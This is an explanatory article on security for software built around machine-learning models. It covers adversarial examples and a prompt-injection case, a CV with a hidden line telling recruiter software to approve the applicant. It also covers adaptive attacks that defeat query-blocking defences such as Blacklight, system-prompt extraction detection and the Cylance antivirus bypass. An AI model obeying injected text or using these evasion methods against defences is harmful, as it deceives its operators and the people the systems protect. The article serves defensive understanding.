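# Systems security for software with machine learning components: how a flaw in the model becomes a flaw in the system, and when the surrounding code helps the attacker

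## Why a flawed model is a problem for the whole system

Machine learning produces software from examples. A programmer who wants a program to recognise stop signs collects labelled photographs. A training procedure then adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the function they define labels most of the photographs correctly. This function is the model. Spam filters, antivirus scanners, driver-assistance systems and chat assistants all combine one or more models with ordinary code. Systems security, an older discipline, studies how to keep complex software behaving properly while somebody tries to make it misbehave, and it assumes that some components will have flaws.

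It is safe to assume that a machine learning model has flaws. Researchers have known since 2013 that small changes to an image can make a neural network mislabel it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) still describe the technology as open to "spectacular failures". They add that the harm may also depend on weaknesses in the infrastructure around the model. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) inspected deployed systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they asked practitioners to work out how an exploit of the model becomes an exploit of the whole system, and whether the programming logic gives attackers an advantage.

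### From training data to action

*SoK*, an early survey of the field (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), describes a running system in four stages: it collects input, processes it, computes an output with the model, and passes the output to something that acts on it. The system also depends on two earlier stages, the training data and the stored model file. Here are all six stages in a network intrusion detector, a program that watches traffic for attacks.

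| Stage | In an intrusion detector | Learned, or ordinary code? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Recordings of past traffic, with attacks marked | Neither; ordinary scripts collect it |
| Stored model file | The parameters, saved to disk | Learned contents; ordinary code writes and loads the file |
| Input preparation | Code groups raw packets into flows and measures them | Ordinary code |
| Model | A function turns the measurements into a probability of attack | Learned |
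| Output handling | Code compares the probability with a threshold | Ordinary code |
| Action | Code blocks further traffic from that address | Ordinary code |

Only the parameters are learned. The ordinary program logic that prepares the model's input, combines or overrides its output and acts on it is the *surrounding code*, and there is usually more of it than newcomers expect. Sens, Knopp and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems*, measured 2,928 open-source Python projects. On average 42% of the source files and 34% of the functions had to do with machine learning. In a hand-classified sample, the projects that served end users came out lower, at 31% and 24%. (The function counts are a floor, since the method misses functions that reach a model through a wrapper.)

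The same team read 26 applications closely. Twenty-three of them contained several models, and in seven the output of one model became the input of another. Fifteen clearly had code that prepared inputs, but only eight clearly had code that processed outputs. Most of that output code only converted formats, although one program validated the actions its model selected. One application chose between alternative models with a chain of 19 if-statements. Two thirds of the projects in the full collection had no unit tests. Many of these projects are prototypes, and commercial products may well be tidier, but a security mistake in code like this could go unnoticed for years.

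### How attackers fool a model

Models are weak under attack because of what training optimises. In the notation of Papernot and colleagues, training looks for the function *h* with the lowest expected loss,

r(h) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ l_h(x, y) ],

where *D* is the probability distribution that inputs *x* and correct answers *y* come from, and *l_h* measures how wrong *h* is on a single pair. The expectation is an average. An input that *D* almost never produces adds almost nothing to it, so a model can score close to perfectly in testing and still be wrong about that input. Ordinary users supply inputs that look more or less like *D*. An attacker chooses *x*, and will choose the worst one available.

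A standard classifier also has no way to reject an input. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) gives the example of a medical insurer whose model classifies people as at high risk of cancer, at high risk of diabetes, or at low risk. If the model is given the records of someone who is only short-sighted, it will still output one of the three classes, because nothing checks whether the input is suitable for the model.

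An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can lead a classifier to label it a speed limit sign. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to favour the wrong label, then shift the pixels slightly in that direction and repeat. Without the parameters, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from the model's outputs, which takes many more tries.

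In *prompt injection*, an attacker places text where a language model will read it, so that the model treats the text as instructions. The attack needs no calculation. It can work because the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate for interview. The software may follow that line as a command instead of reading it as part of the CV.

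### Six principles from 1975

Security engineers had to work with flawed components long before software included machine learning models. In 1974, according to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Jerome Saltzer listed five design principles he saw in Multics, an early multi-user computer system. Saltzer and Schroeder extended the list to eight in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and discussed two more from physical security. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so they offered principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Six of the ten matter most for software with models in it.

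*Least privilege* means that every program and every user gets only the permissions the job needs. Android gives each app its own part of the phone's storage, so a malicious torch app cannot open a banking app's files. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every protected object. This is hard to achieve because checks take time, and programmers tend to save and reuse the result of the last one. If the system checks permission only when a file is opened, a clerk who already has the file open can go on reading it after a manager withdraws access.

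*Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses access unless somebody has explicitly granted it. An office can keep a list of staff to admit or a list of troublemakers to keep out. Either list will contain mistakes, but an employee missing from the first gets locked out and soon complains, while a troublemaker missing from the second gets in unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred the first kind of list for that reason.

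They also advised designers to let users share as few internal mechanisms as possible, the principle of *least common mechanism*, since anything shared could carry information between users. They preferred to supply a new function as a library that each user runs separately, rather than build it into the supervisor program that serves everybody, because a user who distrusts the library can replace it and avoid any mistake in it. *Open design* means that security should not depend on the attacker's ignorance of how the system works. For example, a login program's source code can be public because an attacker who reads it still needs the password.

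*Work factor* is the effort needed to get past a defence, compared with the attacker's resources. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. Someone typing one every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, while a computer trying a million a second would need less than half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder thought this principle fitted computers "only imperfectly". Many mechanisms can't be defeated by systematic trial, so the attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or look for a programming error, and nobody can say how long that will take. The principle fits models better than it fitted the computers of 1975, because an attacker can search for a bad input the way one searches for a short password, and a defender can count the queries.

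"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" says that its design principles "serve best as warnings" rather than absolute rules. A violation shows the designer which part of the design to re-examine.

### Guards, and the line between instructions and data

Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each valuable object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines the modern terms for this. The *trusted computing base* is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure, so an attacker must not be able to influence them. In a desktop computer, it includes the kernel, the core of the operating system. The guard is the *reference monitor*, the part of the trusted computing base that allows or refuses each requested action according to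 a policy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) repeats three classic requirements for such a monitor from the security specialist James Anderson: the system must always invoke it, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

A product that relies on a model to tell safe from unsafe includes the model in its trusted computing base, even if its designers wouldn't say so. The model fails the third requirement because nobody can verify millions of parameters by inspection. Christodorescu and colleagues add that a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves an attacker the other 1% to exploit. They compare this to building on a memory protection that works only with some probability.

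The protection in question is non-executable memory. In a classic attack, the attacker sends a program more data than it has set aside room for, so that the excess spills into neighbouring memory, and then gets the processor to run the spilled data as code. Modern hardware lets the operating system mark each region of memory as writable or executable, but not both. An attacker can still write into memory, but the processor will not run what they wrote. Skilled attackers got around this by stringing together fragments of code already in the program, but the protection still removed the easiest version of the attack.

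Databases also came to separate commands from data. If a website builds a database command by pasting in a visitor's text, it is open to SQL injection, in which that text contains a command written in SQL, the usual language for querying databases. With a prepared statement, the program first sends the database a fixed command with gaps in it, then supplies the visitor's text separately. The database has already interpreted the command, so it treats whatever fills the gaps as data. The security company Malwarebytes dates the first documented SQL injection to 1998 and notes that such attacks still occur, but the problem became manageable once libraries enforced this separation for programmers.

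A language model has no built-in line between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes current defences as attempts to impose these two concepts on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish" them. A confused deputy is a program that an outsider can trick into using its legitimate powers on the outsider's behalf, and the NCSC prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Under that description, the important fact about a model is what it has the power to do.

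### Carrying the principles over to machine learning

In a 2018 keynote, Papernot, then at Google Brain, applied each principle on the 1975 list to machine learning models. For fail-safe defaults, Papernot suggested that a system withhold any prediction the model makes with low confidence. This works against clumsy attackers, who now have to make the model confident in a wrong label. But the confidence figure comes from the same function that the attacker is manipulating. A typical classifier turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one, and an attacker can alter the input to inflate the raw scores and with them the confidence. Papernot points out that high confidence means only that no other label competes for the input, not that the training data contained anything like it. One alternative is to find the training examples whose internal representations in the network are closest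 to the input's and check whether their labels agree. Any such test strict enough to stop attacks will also refuse some honest users.

Complete mediation is easy to apply to machine learning in principle: users are the sources, their queries are the requests, and the model or its prediction is the resource that a reference monitor guards. In practice, many services, such as search engines, answer queries from people they have barely identified, which gives the monitor little basis for a decision. Papernot therefore proposed running the model in isolation and examining the input and output together before deciding whether to release the answer. That decision again depends on the model's unreliable confidence figure.

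Researchers disagree about applying the principle of open design to machine learning models. Papernot held that hiding a model gains the defender little, because an attacker can send it chosen inputs, train a substitute on its answers and look for adversarial examples on the substitute. Many of these will also fool the original, because different models share many of their errors. Evtimov and colleagues stressed that publishing the parameters makes attacks strictly stronger, since calculating a gradient is far more efficient than estimating one. Both points are right, and together they show why the principle fits models badly. Open design was meant to move the secret out of the mechanism and into a key that the owner can easily protect, but a model has no such key. Keeping its parameters private only increases the work an attack takes, and a leak is much harder to repair than a lost password.

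Papernot observed that work factor, the effort needed to defeat a defence, depends a good deal on who moves first. An owner may train a model to respond unusually to a secret trigger, as a watermark for recognising stolen copies. An attacker may use much the same technique to plant a backdoor. Removing such behaviour is often easier than inserting it robustly, so whoever moves first is at a disadvantage. A thief can remove the owner's watermark, just as the owner can remove an attacker's backdoor. With the code around the model, the vendor nearly always moves first, because it ships the code and the attacker can then study it at leisure.

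Seven years later, writers about AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling other programs, known as tools) still disagree about how well the old list of security principles applies. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) says it applies "unchanged principles" to a changed setting, and *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) expects the principles to remain useful. Christodorescu and colleagues are less confident. Least privilege assumes a program with a fixed purpose, whose needs a developer can list in advance, whereas an agent gets its purpose from a user's request, which may change a minute later. All of them accept the principles, but it is unclear whether anybody can yet build the mechanism that each principle requires. On that question, the difficulties that Christodorescu and colleagues list are more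 convincing than the other two papers' assurances.

### Fooling the model and harming the product

*Model-level success* means the attacker makes the model give a wrong or chosen output. *System-level success* means the attacker makes the whole product do something harmful, such as run malware, miss a stop sign or leak a file. System-level success is what hurts customers, but most research on adversarial examples measures model-level success, often as the share of altered test images that a model still labels correctly.

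How much harm a model's error does depends on the rest of the system. Suppose an attacker disguises a malicious connection so that the intrusion detector's model passes it, but a firewall further along blocks that kind of connection anyway. The network is unharmed. Now suppose the attacker makes a customer's harmless traffic look like an attack. The model's error is no bigger than before, but the surrounding code responds by blocking the customer's address, so the attacker has used the security product to cut the customer off. Papernot describes a similar case, in which the availability of an entire network depends on the integrity of one detection model. The model's security also depends on the computer that hosts it, because an attacker who controls that computer, or the file the model loads from, doesn't need to fool the model.

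### Three questions about the surrounding code

Deciding whether code helps the attacker takes judgement, and no published checklist is enough to decide it. The three questions below are a working test based on work factor, least privilege and how attackers usually behave. They apply equally to a virus scanner and a chat assistant.

How much a model's errors help an attacker depends on how the surrounding code combines the model's answers. A spammer who sends a thousand messages needs only one to arrive. A traveller with a forged passport has to get past the check-in desk, the border officer and the gate, and fails at the first refusal. The model may be equally accurate in both situations. But a small error rate that is harmless when the attacker must pass every check makes a breach almost certain when one success is enough and the attacker can try many times.

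When a system refuses an input, the refusal can hinder the attacker or help them. A cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong PINs limits a thief to three guesses. A login page that reveals whether the name or the password was wrong helps the attacker, who can then search for each separately. A model's refusal can help even more if it comes with a numerical score, because the attacker learns whether the last change to the input helped. Evtimov and colleagues recommend that a system stop passing inputs to its models, and stop revealing their responses, after it has received several wrong inputs. Papernot saw no clear way to tell an attacker's exploratory queries from ordinary use, so such a lockout will also block some honest users, and it does nothing against an attacker who can rehearse on a private copy of the model.

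Under the principle of least privilege, the code should give the model's output no more authority than the task needs. An agent asked for a summary does not need to send email, yet Christodorescu and colleagues observe that agents typically have the same access to every tool, whatever the task. *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025) reports that the NCSC advises reducing the risk and impact of prompt injection without counting on a cure, and considering whether to use a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable. Limiting authority can make these assistants less appealing, since people adopt them largely because they act without asking.

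In the recruiter's CV software, the effect of the same flaw in the model depends on how the rest of the system works. If the program books interviews by itself, a hidden line of text in a CV gets the applicant an interview. If applicants can resubmit and see the result at once, each rejection helps them improve the line. If the program only sorts the CVs for a recruiter to read, the line moves that CV nearer the top.

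## An audit of deployed vision systems at Microsoft

In the recruiter's software, the code around the model determined how much damage a fooled model could do. Evtimov and colleagues found much the same in products with millions of users. Their team included specialists in machine learning theory, AI safety, reliability and systems security, and had full access to the systems it attacked inside Microsoft. The vulnerabilities often came from the way ordinary program logic combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them.

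The paper names no product, doesn't count the vulnerabilities and reports no success rate for any attack. The abstract describes one product, while the introduction mentions several systems. Some of the experiments involved vision systems and most of the examples are visual, but the paper doesn't say that all the systems were vision systems. When it says "often", readers therefore have to rely on the judgment of experienced people who saw the code.

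Studies with this kind of access are rare. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences published between 2019 and 2021, and found that four fifths of them ran their experiments on benchmarks. Other evidence from inside Microsoft agrees with the audit, though. USENIX's *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* describes an exercise in which a Microsoft team attacked systems that rely on machine learning. Access control and permissions mattered most for protecting the models.

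The audit also raised doubts about the attack most papers study, a tiny change to the pixels of a digital image. Most attackers who matter to a deployed product can't edit the pixels its model receives, and those who can have no reason to keep the change small.

### How one model's mistake reaches the next

Models in these systems often acted on the outputs of other models. The paper describes the resulting failure only in general terms, so this example is invented. An office door has a camera and two models. The face finder locates a face in the picture, and the matcher compares it with photographs of the staff.

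1. A visitor holds up a patterned card, and the face finder wrongly marks the card as a face.
2. The code cuts out that part of the picture and sends it to the matcher. It makes no check of its own, since finding faces was the face finder's job.
3. The matcher has only ever learned from faces and cannot answer "this is not a face". It returns the employee whose photograph is nearest, with a score that means nothing for a card.
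4. The code compares the score with a threshold. If the score is high enough, the door opens.

Testing the matcher on more faces would not reveal this problem. Raising its accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would not solve it, because both figures measure accuracy on faces and the attacker's input is not a face.

According to Evtimov and colleagues, an attacker who designs the invalid input can compromise the full system. An input that is merely strange can also help the attacker, because the later models and code then behave in ways that nobody specified and expose information about the system. For example, if the office door displays the name of the closest-matching employee whenever it refuses somebody, a visitor with a stack of cards can learn which employee each card matches most closely.

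Complete mediation would have caught the error at step 2, where the code relies on an earlier check instead of making its own. The obvious repair is a test between the two models that rejects anything doubtful. This slows every visit and sometimes keeps an employee outside, and the test may well have to be another model.

### Locking out an attacker who keeps trying

The team's attacks seldom worked the first time, even though the team knew every software component and the model's parameters and configuration. Evtimov and colleagues recommended a lockout because an attacker who expects to fail needs to try again and learn from each failure. They cited an existing design from *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019).

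That defence suits an online service whose users need an account. Estimating a gradient takes many queries about nearly identical images, which ordinary customers rarely send. The service therefore stores each account's recent queries. A separate neural network, the encoder *E*, turns every image into a short list of numbers, so that images that look alike get similar lists. For each new image *x*, the service finds the *k* most similar stored images and averages their distances:

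d(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖, for i = 1 to k.

If *d(x)* falls below a threshold, the service cancels the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of a large collection of ordinary images. They measured the difficulty of an attack by the number of accounts the attacker loses before succeeding, assuming each one requires a credit card or a phone number. They also acknowledged that the service can't detect attacks prepared offline.

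In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) needed only 2 to 21 accounts to complete attacks on this defence, and at least 98% of the attacks succeeded. Newer attack methods need fewer queries.

A later defence, Blacklight, tried to make the number of accounts irrelevant. It compares each query with those of all users and refuses any that is too similar, without banning anybody. The store is emptied once a day, and Blacklight's designers calculated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years. (A store that everyone shares goes against least common mechanism, because a refusal can tell one user what another has sent.)

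Blacklight stopped every standard attack that Feng and colleagues tried. They then built adaptive attacks that make use of its refusals. Each refusal shows that the last query was too similar to an earlier one, so the attacker can learn how different queries must be and make them just different enough to be accepted. On each of three image collections, at least one of these attacks beat Blacklight for 99% or more of the test images. Commercial services charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so the defence added from under $1 to about $18 to the cost of an adversarial example.

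Tightening the defence hurt customers more than attackers. Making Blacklight refuse a wider range of similar queries raised its false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The researchers also considered answering suspicious queries with random labels, but a customer who sent the same picture twice might get two different labels, and an attacker would get a wrong answer without altering the image.

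### Query-blocking since 2023

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a stateful defence can detect at a given rate of false alarms. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues that measuring this trade-off reliably requires an attacker who adapts to the defence.

The false alarms are hard to avoid because a security camera sends thousands of nearly identical frames, which any defence that only measures similarity would flag as an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) added a test of the model's answers over time. An attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, so the scores follow a pattern that the scores for a camera's frames should lack. The system detected all the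 attack sequences in the main tests and withstood the adaptive method of Feng and colleagues, with false alarms in up to 6% of cases. If that rate applied per customer, a service with 10,000 honest customers could wrongly suspect up to 600 of them.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) presents an attack that varies its queries at random and needs only the model's final label. Blacklight never detected this attack but caught competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time.

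Another approach is to answer the query but distort the information an attacker can get from it. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) adjusts the probabilities a model reports so that gradients estimated from them are misleading. The model needs no retraining. Its correct predictions stay the same, so the method probably does little against an attacker who uses only the labels.

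Researchers have also applied the lockout idea to language models. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector called AdvGuard, which looks for a series of questions that gradually extracts a chatbot's hidden instructions. AdvGuard limited two automated attacks on four small models. Both attacks refine their questions using earlier replies, but neither was designed to evade AdvGuard. Query-blocking for images also looked strong until somebody designed an attack to evade it. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) aims to detect people who copy a language model by collecting its answers. Its detector examines stretches of traffic from many users together, because a copier can spread the queries over several accounts and mix them with ordinary requests.

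The audit's advice on lockouts was reasonable, but a lockout is a weaker barrier than it seemed in 2020. It still stops careless attackers, and it works better where a new account is expensive. Giving attackers less to learn from may help more. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a spam-fighting system at Facebook whose effects ordinary users can barely observe. Spammers may not know whether, when or why the system acted, but the same is true of honest users who lose a post by mistake.

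### Models that check one another

Evtimov and colleagues also advised using several models that check each other's answers. The appeal is easy to calculate. If model A misses 10% of attacks, model B misses 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1%. In general, though,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed),

and an attacker can search for inputs that push the last term towards 1. Models trained on similar data already share many errors before anyone starts searching. The audit left open whether one input can reliably fool both a model and the model that guards it.

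The closest test in the later work involved detectors of suspicious queries. Feng and colleagues combined Blacklight with PIHA, another query-blocking defence, and attacked the pair as a single system. The combination stopped all six standard attacks, but the adaptive versions succeeded 63% to 95% of the time without being changed to suit the pair. Combining detectors also adds their false alarms together. Both detectors look for similar images, so they share a weakness, and the result applies less to models that examine quite different evidence.

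The audit recommended using different evidence, for example by combining a camera with another kind of sensor. Video can provide more evidence without a second sensor. The audit found that a physical object made to fool a model usually worked in some frames and failed in others, so rapid changes in the model's answer could reveal an attack. Whether this helps the defender depends on the code. Suppose an object fools the model in 30% of frames, independently each time. A program that acts only after five consecutive frames agree will be wrong on a given run of five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. At 30 frames a second, a program that acts on any single frame will be wrong within one second with probability 1 − 0.7³⁰, or more than 99.99%. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so neither figure would be so extreme in practice.

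### Rejecting invalid inputs

The audit then assessed how well four ordinary security practices worked for software with models in it. The most basic is to reject invalid input. A web form strips out characters that could turn a name into a database command. By the same reasoning, a voice assistant should reject a recording of its owner, and a car should ignore a picture of a road sign on an advertisement.

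In the systems the team examined, the methods for keeping out invalid inputs were cruder and less reliable than the models they protected. Often nobody could define a valid input. A rule can limit a postcode to eight characters, but no simple rule separates a real stop sign from a good photograph of one. A learned filter needs labelled examples, and the large image collections had no separate labels for printed or projected objects. For speech, the standard collection for detecting fake recordings had 18,000 utterances, compared with more than 65,000 in a collection for recognising spoken commands. A learned filter is also likely to be vulnerable to adversarial examples itself.

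The program must also do something safe after it rejects an input. Under fail-safe defaults, the office door can simply stay shut. The principle is less useful for a car at motorway speed, where stopping suddenly because a sign looks odd may be more dangerous than misreading the sign.

### Independent testing and secret parameters

Designers tend to overlook their own mistakes, so security engineers want other people to look for them, and one way to allow this is to publish the design. But publishing a model's parameters makes it easier to attack, and according to the audit, the people who built these systems preferred to keep the details hidden. The paper could only call for research into models that are safe to publish.

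Private testing avoids that drawback, but models are hard to test thoroughly. A tester normally divides a program into small parts and checks the unusual cases of each. A model can't be divided this way, and as a whole it is too complex for a tester to work out its unusual cases. Some researchers have adapted code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests run, to measure how many of a network's artificial neurons the tests activate. High coverage shows that the tests were varied, but an attacker may still find an input that activates the same neurons in a harmful combination.

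The audit suggests a practical compromise, in which an outside team works with the full parameters but agrees to keep them private, as this team did with the products' names. The company gets an expert examination without revealing anything to attackers, but the public cannot check the result.

### Updating a model that other code relies on

Software companies can sometimes patch a newly discovered hole within hours, but Evtimov and colleagues found that models could stay vulnerable for long periods because other code depended on their exact behaviour. Suppose a photo service stores a list of numbers for each picture and finds similar pictures by comparing the lists. A safer model produces different numbers, so the service can't compare a new list with an old one. In systems like this, they saw old models running beside their replacements until the new ones had processed enough data. Until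 then, engineers also couldn't adapt the code that used the models' output.

Even a single threshold in the surrounding code can make a product less safe when a new model replaces the old one, including when the new model is better at separating malicious files from good ones. If the old model gave most malicious files a score above 0.9 and the new one gives them about 0.7, code that blocks everything above 0.8 will start letting them through.

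The team had more success leaving the classifier unchanged and putting separate defensive programs in front of it, which engineers could change quickly when a new attack appeared. This is a sensible emergency measure, but the classifier keeps its flaw, and anyone who gets past the defenses can exploit it. Each defensive program also adds another output for the surrounding code to combine, and the audit often found vulnerabilities in that code.

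### A shared record of failures

The fourth practice is to share failures. Conventional software has the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known flaw a unique number so that everyone can refer to it. Evtimov and colleagues wanted a similar list for models that included the inputs that caused each failure. If one company submitted videos in which its detector missed a pedestrian, others could train on them.

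Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, examined what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. US federal civilian agencies must patch known vulnerabilities, and "known" usually means listed in a national database that accepts only flaws with a CVE number. Commercial scanning tools work in much the same way, so a flaw without a number may never reach the people who decide what to fix.

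CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software vulnerabilities at Carnegie Mellon University, had published one note about a flaw in machine learning algorithms. It warned that an attacker can make classifiers trained by gradient descent give arbitrary wrong answers. The note had an internal reference but no CVE number, although the CVE rules would have allowed one, according to Spring and colleagues. Administrators normally respond to a CVE number by installing a fix, but nobody has a general fix for adversarial examples. A number that applied to nearly every classifier would not help them decide what to do.

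The vulnerabilities the audit stressed are easier to record because a vendor can fix program logic that combines two models incorrectly and say which versions contain the mistake. The CVE system already handled ordinary programming errors in machine learning libraries.

Other records describe methods of attack rather than flaws in particular products. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced a shared catalogue of threats to machine learning systems, released by Microsoft, the non-profit organisation MITRE and 11 contributing organisations. The catalogue was the forerunner of MITRE ATLAS, and official guidance now cites ATLAS's list of countermeasures. Such a catalogue helps designers work out what to defend against, but it doesn't show customers whether a product they have bought is vulnerable.

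### From advice to official controls

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) turns much of this advice into rules. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

The American equivalent is less advanced. NIST is writing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January, scheduled the first drafts for release by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). On 20 October, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only that outline and a concept paper from 2025. NIST had renamed the project because an executive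 order in September directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

| Advice from the audit | ETSI standard | NIST outline |
|---|---|---|
| Reject invalid inputs | Required: design for attacks and unexpected inputs; check and clean inputs | Input validation is on the list of proposed controls |
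| Get independent testing | Recommended: use independent testers with relevant skills | Penetration testing is on the list of proposed controls |
| Update safely | Required where possible: security patches. Recommended: test a major update as a new model | Analyse how even minor configuration changes alter the model's behaviour |
| Share failures | Required: publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Reuse lessons from earlier deployments |
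| Limit repeated attempts | Required: controls on attacks through a public interface, such as rate limits | Monitor for attempts to extract information about the model |

The standard's requirements are specific about procedures but vague about results. A company can check whether it has published a reporting policy, but it can't easily show that its system will "withstand" adversarial attacks, because researchers keep breaking defences that had seemed to do so. Independent testing might help show this, but the standard only recommends it. The standard also has no specific rule about how code should combine the outputs of several models. The nearest provisions require an inventory of components and their connections, and limits on the system's permissions elsewhere, so a product could probably meet every requirement and still have the same mistake as the office door.

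The NIST outline does address failed attempts, noting that a command the system can't execute may still produce a response that helps an attacker refine the next one.

### When software does the searching

The audit based much of its advice on work factor. A rough account of the attacker's cost is

C = (queries × price per query) + (accounts × price per account) + (hours of skilled work × hourly wage).

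An attack might need 10,000 queries at $1.50 per thousand, two accounts at $5 each and 40 hours of work at $50 an hour. It would cost $15 + $10 + $2,000 = $2,025, nearly all of it for labour. If an AI agent can write and debug the attack for $50 of computing, the total drops to $75, even though the defender's limits on queries and accounts haven't changed.

These prices are invented, but people in the industry also regard labour as the main expense. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious mark on them, rather than calculating an adversarial example. The same paper reports that real attackers mostly guess and use simple tricks, and that companies therefore give adversarial examples a low priority. AI agents that write and test software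 make the engineering cheaper, so companies have less reason to count on attackers staying unsophisticated.

The research from 2026 supports part of this argument. The random-query attack that evaded Blacklight shows that an automated search can avoid a fixed rule about similar queries, and its inventors also ran it against commercial image services, including Google's, Tencent's and Baidu's. The two automated attacks in the AdvGuard experiments adjust their own queries without human input. But these experiments count queries, detections and successes, not the hours of skilled work an AI agent saves, so the size of the effect is uncertain even if its direction is fairly clear.

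When searching for attacks takes little effort, some barriers weaken much more than others. A design that was safe because few people understood it loses most of its protection. Barriers outside the attacker's computer last longer. Evtimov and colleagues observed that someone who has to make a physical object and place it in front of a camera has far more work to do than someone who can replace the image file. An AI agent can design the object and rehearse the attack in simulation, but somebody still has to put the object there. Strict permissions also remain useful, because an attacker who finds a thousand ways to fool a model gains little if the model has no authority to do harm.

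Defenders can run the same searches before they release a product, and the audit called for research into automating them, which would help defenders find more flaws sooner. They could then patch a mistake in the surrounding code the same day, but fixing a flaw in the model might have to wait until a replacement model had processed enough data for the rest of the system to use.

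## Two security products: an exception list and exposed scores

Antivirus software is a hard test for a learned model because malware writers are trying to evade it. In July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber described in detail how it had bypassed a leading product from Cylance, which BlackBerry owned. Traditional antivirus programs look for known malicious files, so a small change to a file can be enough to evade them. Cylance sold its neural network as a way to recognise new malware. Skylight's first experiment supported that claim. The firm changed a single byte of Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords, and Cylance's product still blocked the file.

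### How Cylance scored a file

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the product judged a Windows program.

1. A parser took the file apart and recorded its properties, such as the number of sections, the date stamp and every piece of readable text.
2. Code compared each property with values stored alongside the model and raised or lowered entries in a list of 7,000 numbers, the features. For the date stamp alone there were 3,523 ranges to compare.
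3. A neural network turned the 7,000 features into one score. The product's log showed scores on a scale from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the safest.
4. A second mechanism checked whether the file closely resembled one of a few dozen listed families of programs. If it did, the listing overrode the network's score. A listing could mark a family as safe or as malicious.

The network in step 3 was small. It multiplied the features *x* by three tables of numbers, *A*, *B* and *C*, and applied a simple curve after each multiplication:

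score = g( C · f( B · f( A · x ) ) ).

The first table reduced 7,000 numbers to 256, the second turned those into another 256, and the third produced the score. Together they held 7,000 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256, or about 1.86 million, learned weights.

Step 4 used a separate set of measurements, *z*. Each listed family had a central point *c*, called a centroid, and the override applied if the distance ‖z − c‖ was below a threshold. Skylight did not know why Cylance had added the override, but thought the most likely reason was that the network kept misjudging certain popular programs and adding an exception was quicker than improving the network.

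### The exception list as a clue

Much of the press coverage blamed the exception list. SC Media attributed the model's bias to programmers who had whitelisted a video game's files. Skylight considered but abandoned the attack this might suggest, which was to disguise malware as the game so that step 4 would allow it. To resemble a listed family, the malware would have had to match thousands of features, some of them extremely hard to change in a working program.

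The features based on text looked easier, because an attacker can add text to a program without changing what the program does. For each piece of text in a file, the parser calculated a hash, a short number derived from the text, and looked it up in a large table. Every match changed some of the features. But the table contained only hashes, which can't be turned back into the original text, so Skylight still didn't know which text to add.

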